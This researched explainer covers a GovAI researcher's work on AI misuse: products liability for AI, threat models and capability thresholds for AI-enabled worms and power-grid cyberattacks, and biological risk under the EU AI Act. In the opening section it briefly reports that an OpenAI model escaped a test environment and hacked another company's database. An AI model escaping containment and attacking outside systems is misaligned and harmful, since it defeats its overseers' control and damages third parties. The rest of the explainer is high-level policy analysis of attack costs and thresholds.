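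Courts have disagreed about whether other software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeal court that called the Lyft app a product in 2025. In 2023 a California state court had held that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them. He considers it unsettled whether AI models are products. Even if they are, products liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not normally apply to a model that is stolen or that a company uses internally. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database, much like the worm in the first case in the 2024 essay.

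California no longer lets defendants avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which removes one possible defence in the essay's second case. California and New York also require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

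More rulings may come soon. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court grouped several lawsuits against OpenAI. The order was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI denies that it is, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, a report on three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

The Florida suits also raise the problem of intentional misuse. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Van der Merwe and his co-authors had expected public warnings about misuse to count against developers. Such warnings show that a company could foresee violent misuse in general but not that it could foresee a particular attack, so the outcome may depend on which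 the court requires.

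## What does his work on AI misuse at GovAI find?

GovAI's staff page lists two reports on AI misuse among van der Merwe's publications. In one, he and his co-authors conclude that a $100 billion cyberattack on the US power grid would take so much organisation that it is a poor basis for deciding when AI companies should adopt costly safety measures. They think a $10 billion attack may be a better basis. The other report recommends changes to how developers handle biological risks under the European Union's AI Act.

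### Threat models and capability thresholds

AI companies test whether their models can do things that would help an attacker, such as finding flaws in software. But neither a high score nor a low one proves whether a model is dangerous. A model with a high score, for example, may help only with steps that attackers already find easy.

A threat model links what an AI model can do to the harm that might follow. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI report, specifies the type of attack, the ability that makes it possible, the people who might carry it out and the damage, and then estimates the size of the risk. In computer security, "threat model" usually refers more narrowly to a description of the attackers, routes and defences relevant to a particular target.

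Threat models can help developers set capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they commit to take specified safety measures. If lacking one skill is all that stops many people from causing great harm, a developer can test models for that skill and take those measures once a model has it.

Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves, come close to this case. Halstead and Righetti estimate that of the worst two, both in 2017, WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both used powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had built and another group had leaked. Halstead and Righetti conclude that building such tools is much harder than the rest of the work. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers do it alone in three months, their model implies extra damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a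 year. The estimate relies partly on a survey of about 20 people, and they treat it as an order-of-magnitude guide. They thank van der Merwe for his comments.

How much harm is too much is a separate judgment. California's frontier AI law uses a figure of $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage. Companies also disagree about whether to have a threshold for cyberattacks. Halstead and Righetti point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind include cyber risk in their safety policies, but Anthropic does not.

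### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* covers a scenario with the same $100 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti cite the report, under an earlier title, as forthcoming work by "van der Merwe, Matthew, et al." He was therefore listed first among its co-authors at that stage, though the order may have changed before publication. The report came out in 2026, since it was still forthcoming when Halstead and Righetti finished their own report that year.

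He was already helping others with work on AI misuse in late 2024. Tomes (2024) thanked him and Luca Righetti, then at Open Philanthropy, in *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a post on the forum LessWrong from a two-week research sprint.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors estimate that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about $143 per person per day. The American economy produces roughly $240 per person per day, so the estimate amounts to losing a little over half of normal output in the blacked-out area. This seems plausible for a rich country without power, though some businesses would catch up afterwards and others would lose stock or equipment as well as sales.

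They call this four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The best-known case is the Russian military's 2015 attack on Ukraine, which cut power to more than 200,000 people for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The table uses six hours for "several hours."

| Blackout | People | Duration | Person-days | Multiple of Ukraine |
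|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 200,000 | 6 hours | 50,000 | 1 |
| $10 billion attack, at $143 per person-day | 10 million | 7 days | 70 million | 1,400 |
| $100 billion attack | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million | 14,000 |

If the Ukrainian blackout lasted only three hours, the last figure would be 28,000, which is still four orders of magnitude.

Other estimates of the cost are much higher. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes a scenario from Lloyd's of London and Cambridge University in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, causing losses of up to $1 trillion. At $143 per person-day, those people would have to go without power for about 75 days to lose that much. The Lloyd's figure is an upper limit, but the gap between the estimates suggests that the size of blackout needed to cause $100 billion of damage depends heavily on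 how one counts the losses.

### Why organisation is the main constraint

The authors considered two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascade of failures and then preventing recovery. They found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. The main constraint appears to be operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

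The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale of operational capacity. Halstead and Righetti use it in their report on worms and add rough estimates, from their survey, of how many actors have reached each level but no higher. These estimates give an idea of how rare the higher levels are.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
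| 2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | 10 | Months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| 5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The contrast with worms matters for policy because a company can test whether its model can build powerful hacking tools, but a model that can might bring a $100 billion grid attack only slightly closer. The attackers would still need people who understand power systems and a way to coordinate the attack. Halstead and Righetti make the same distinction for attacks on critical infrastructure in general, citing a 2026 working paper by van der Merwe and Righetti.

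### Who would AI help?

Van der Merwe and his co-authors then ask whose abilities AI would change. For a small criminal group to cause a $100 billion blackout, AI would have to supply most of the organisation that the group lacks. They think a model that could do this would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so its developer would need strong safeguards anyway, and costly measures aimed only at the grid would add little.

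The most powerful states may already be able to carry out the attack. Outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back. Making the attack easier would not remove that danger, so the authors consider the effect of AI on the risk from these states unclear.

The exception for active conflict is important because fear of escalation might not restrain either side in a war between major powers. On 3 January 2026, Caracas lost power while American forces were seizing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An article from Georgia Tech attributes the blackout to a cyber operation, not to bombs or severed power lines. The blackout affected one city, so it is weak evidence that anyone could black out much of a continent, but it is evidence that a leading state will attack a grid once it has decided to use force.

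Less powerful states are a harder case for the argument. North Korea and Iran have far less capacity than the United States or China, so AI could make more difference to them, and they may be less cautious. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that Iran is already carrying out attacks against the UK (Burrows, 2026, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*). But both countries would still have to fear American retaliation, and an attack on 100 million people would be hard to pass off as a minor provocation.

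### The case for a $10 billion threshold

The authors conclude that the $100 billion scenario is poorly suited to triggering costly measures designed for it. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear "qualitatively easier" to them and may provide more useful thresholds. A threshold is most useful if a model could cross it before becoming dangerous in many other ways, and if crossing it would let someone do harm they could not have done before. A smaller attack is more likely to meet both conditions.

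Smaller attacks may also suit a state that wants to avoid a war. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which an organisation at the fourth level of RAND's scale cuts off power to about a million American electricity customers. The organisation wants to cause billions of dollars in direct losses and undermine public confidence, without doing enough harm to make retaliation certain. Such an attacker would have a reason to keep the damage well below $100 billion even if it could cause more.

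A $10 billion grid attack would still be extraordinary. At the same cost per person-day, it would leave 10 million people without power for a week, 1,400 times the disruption in Ukraine. The NotPetya cyberattack did cost $10 billion, but it damaged data on computers around the world rather than causing a long blackout.

Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because more models would reach it and developers would have to pay for safeguards, or withhold useful abilities, to prevent a smaller loss. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a $10 billion attack is and how much the safeguards would reduce that likelihood. The authors tentatively prefer the lower figure, but they still consider the larger scenario useful for understanding risks to infrastructure, including less damaging ones.

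### Whether newer AI models change the picture

AI could weaken the constraint if it became good at organising attacks as well as at the technical work. Halstead and Righetti report rapid progress on the technical work. When their survey began in July 2025, frontier models were good at finding flaws in software but weak at building tools to exploit them. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was dramatically better at building these tools.

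Attackers would need more than better hacking tools to cause the $100 billion blackout. They would also have to coordinate operations against dozens or hundreds of targets and keep the power off for a week while engineers worked to restore it. Progress at building tools is at most indirect evidence that AI could help with those tasks.

In Halstead and Righetti's survey, which ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to give moderately skilled hackers the crucial ability for worms in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. After Mythos arrived, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates appeared conservative.

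Burrows reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to improve and scale up existing attack methods more than it finds new weaknesses. This matters because a huge grid attack requires scale. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the centre thinks Britain should prepare for such an attack within two years, and that it considers China probably the best equipped to carry one out. Axios' *The Big One* (2026), which draws on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, suggests that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by scaling and speeding up the tools attackers already have.

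The American grid is also becoming a larger target for cyberattacks as it expands to supply the AI industry. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) reports a senior US energy official as saying that the threat was intensifying, though the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach.

None of this undermines the authors' reasoning about thresholds. If AI agents became able to coordinate hundreds of attacks, a $100 billion blackout would be more likely, but the same agents could also do great damage elsewhere. A company that waited for evidence of the blackout scenario before adding safeguards would act too late.

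### Biological risks and the EU AI Act

The other report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, recommends ways to strengthen how developers of advanced AI models assess, mitigate and report biological risks, according to GovAI's one-sentence summary. The staff page connects van der Merwe with the report but gives no date or list of authors, so it does not show how much of the work is his.

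The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test for that risk and reduce it. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. One example it gives is making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice to help companies comply. ASIS's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* describes the code as aimed mainly at companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

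The rules may miss some of the most relevant models. A briefing by the law firm CMS, *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025), warns that the Commission's guidelines focus on models that generate language and other media, and may leave out specialised biological models that could help design new pathogens. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) consider the Act's wording ambiguous on this point. They want the duties to cover ESM3, a biological model, and others like it, so that developers would have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

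*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews the literature to see whether the evidence justified the focus on biological risk in AI policy. It recommends concentrating on models built or trained for biological tasks rather than on all general-purpose models, which would mean that a report about general-purpose models focuses partly on the wrong ones.

The evidence has changed since then. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, describes a "fundamental shift" over the previous year in how AI relates to biological research. This is a good reason not to rely on a review from 2024. But better AI performance in biology does not by itself show that more people could make a weapon, just as better hacking tools are not enough to black out a country. Whether more people could make one depends on whether AI helps with the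 steps that now stop them.

GovAI is also helping the EU to study these questions. In February 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI announced that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to lead a three-year project on CBRN risks, which will produce threat models, risk thresholds and tests of frontier AI models. The announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners and GovAI as a subcontractor for threat modelling. The work matches van der Merwe's specialism, but no public source names him as a participant.
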